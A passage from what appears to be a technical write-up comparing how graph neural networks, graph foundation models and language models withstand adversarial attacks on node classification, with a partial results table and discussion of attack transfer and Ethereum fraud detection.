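| Language models given text | 3.10% | 21.19% |
| Language models given graph tokens | 2.45% | 20.27% |

The language models hold up well against structural attacks because they also receive the target node's own text, which those attacks leave unchanged. Rewriting that text does much more damage.

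Models within each group varied widely around the average. Among the GNN-based models, ZeroG lost 40% of its accuracy to structural attacks and OFA only 2%. But OFA had little accuracy to lose. On one network of products with 24 classes, it labelled just 0.27% of nodes correctly before any attack, far below random guessing. Among the models given graph tokens, GraphGPT and GOFA lost 15% and 14%, while the other three improved by 5 to 6%, so the group's average change was close to zero.

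The choice of surrogate may also favour the language models. Changes designed to mislead a GCN are more likely to mislead other GNNs than language models, so the low figures partly reflect poor transfer. An attack designed for a language model might do more damage, as adapted attacks did against defended GNNs in Mujkanovic and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark covers only node classification and includes no GAN-based attack.

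Pre-training on many graphs evidently does not make a model robust by itself. When Guo and colleagues randomly deleted half of all links, OFA's accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, while that of an ordinary GAT fell by 1.5. Adding strong random noise to the features lowered OFA's accuracy by 12 points and the GAT's by 1.3.

The language models' resistance to changed links would also help less on Ethereum. A paper's abstract describes its topic regardless of its citations, but an Ethereum account has little to describe it apart from its payments, and the fraudster can add more of those.
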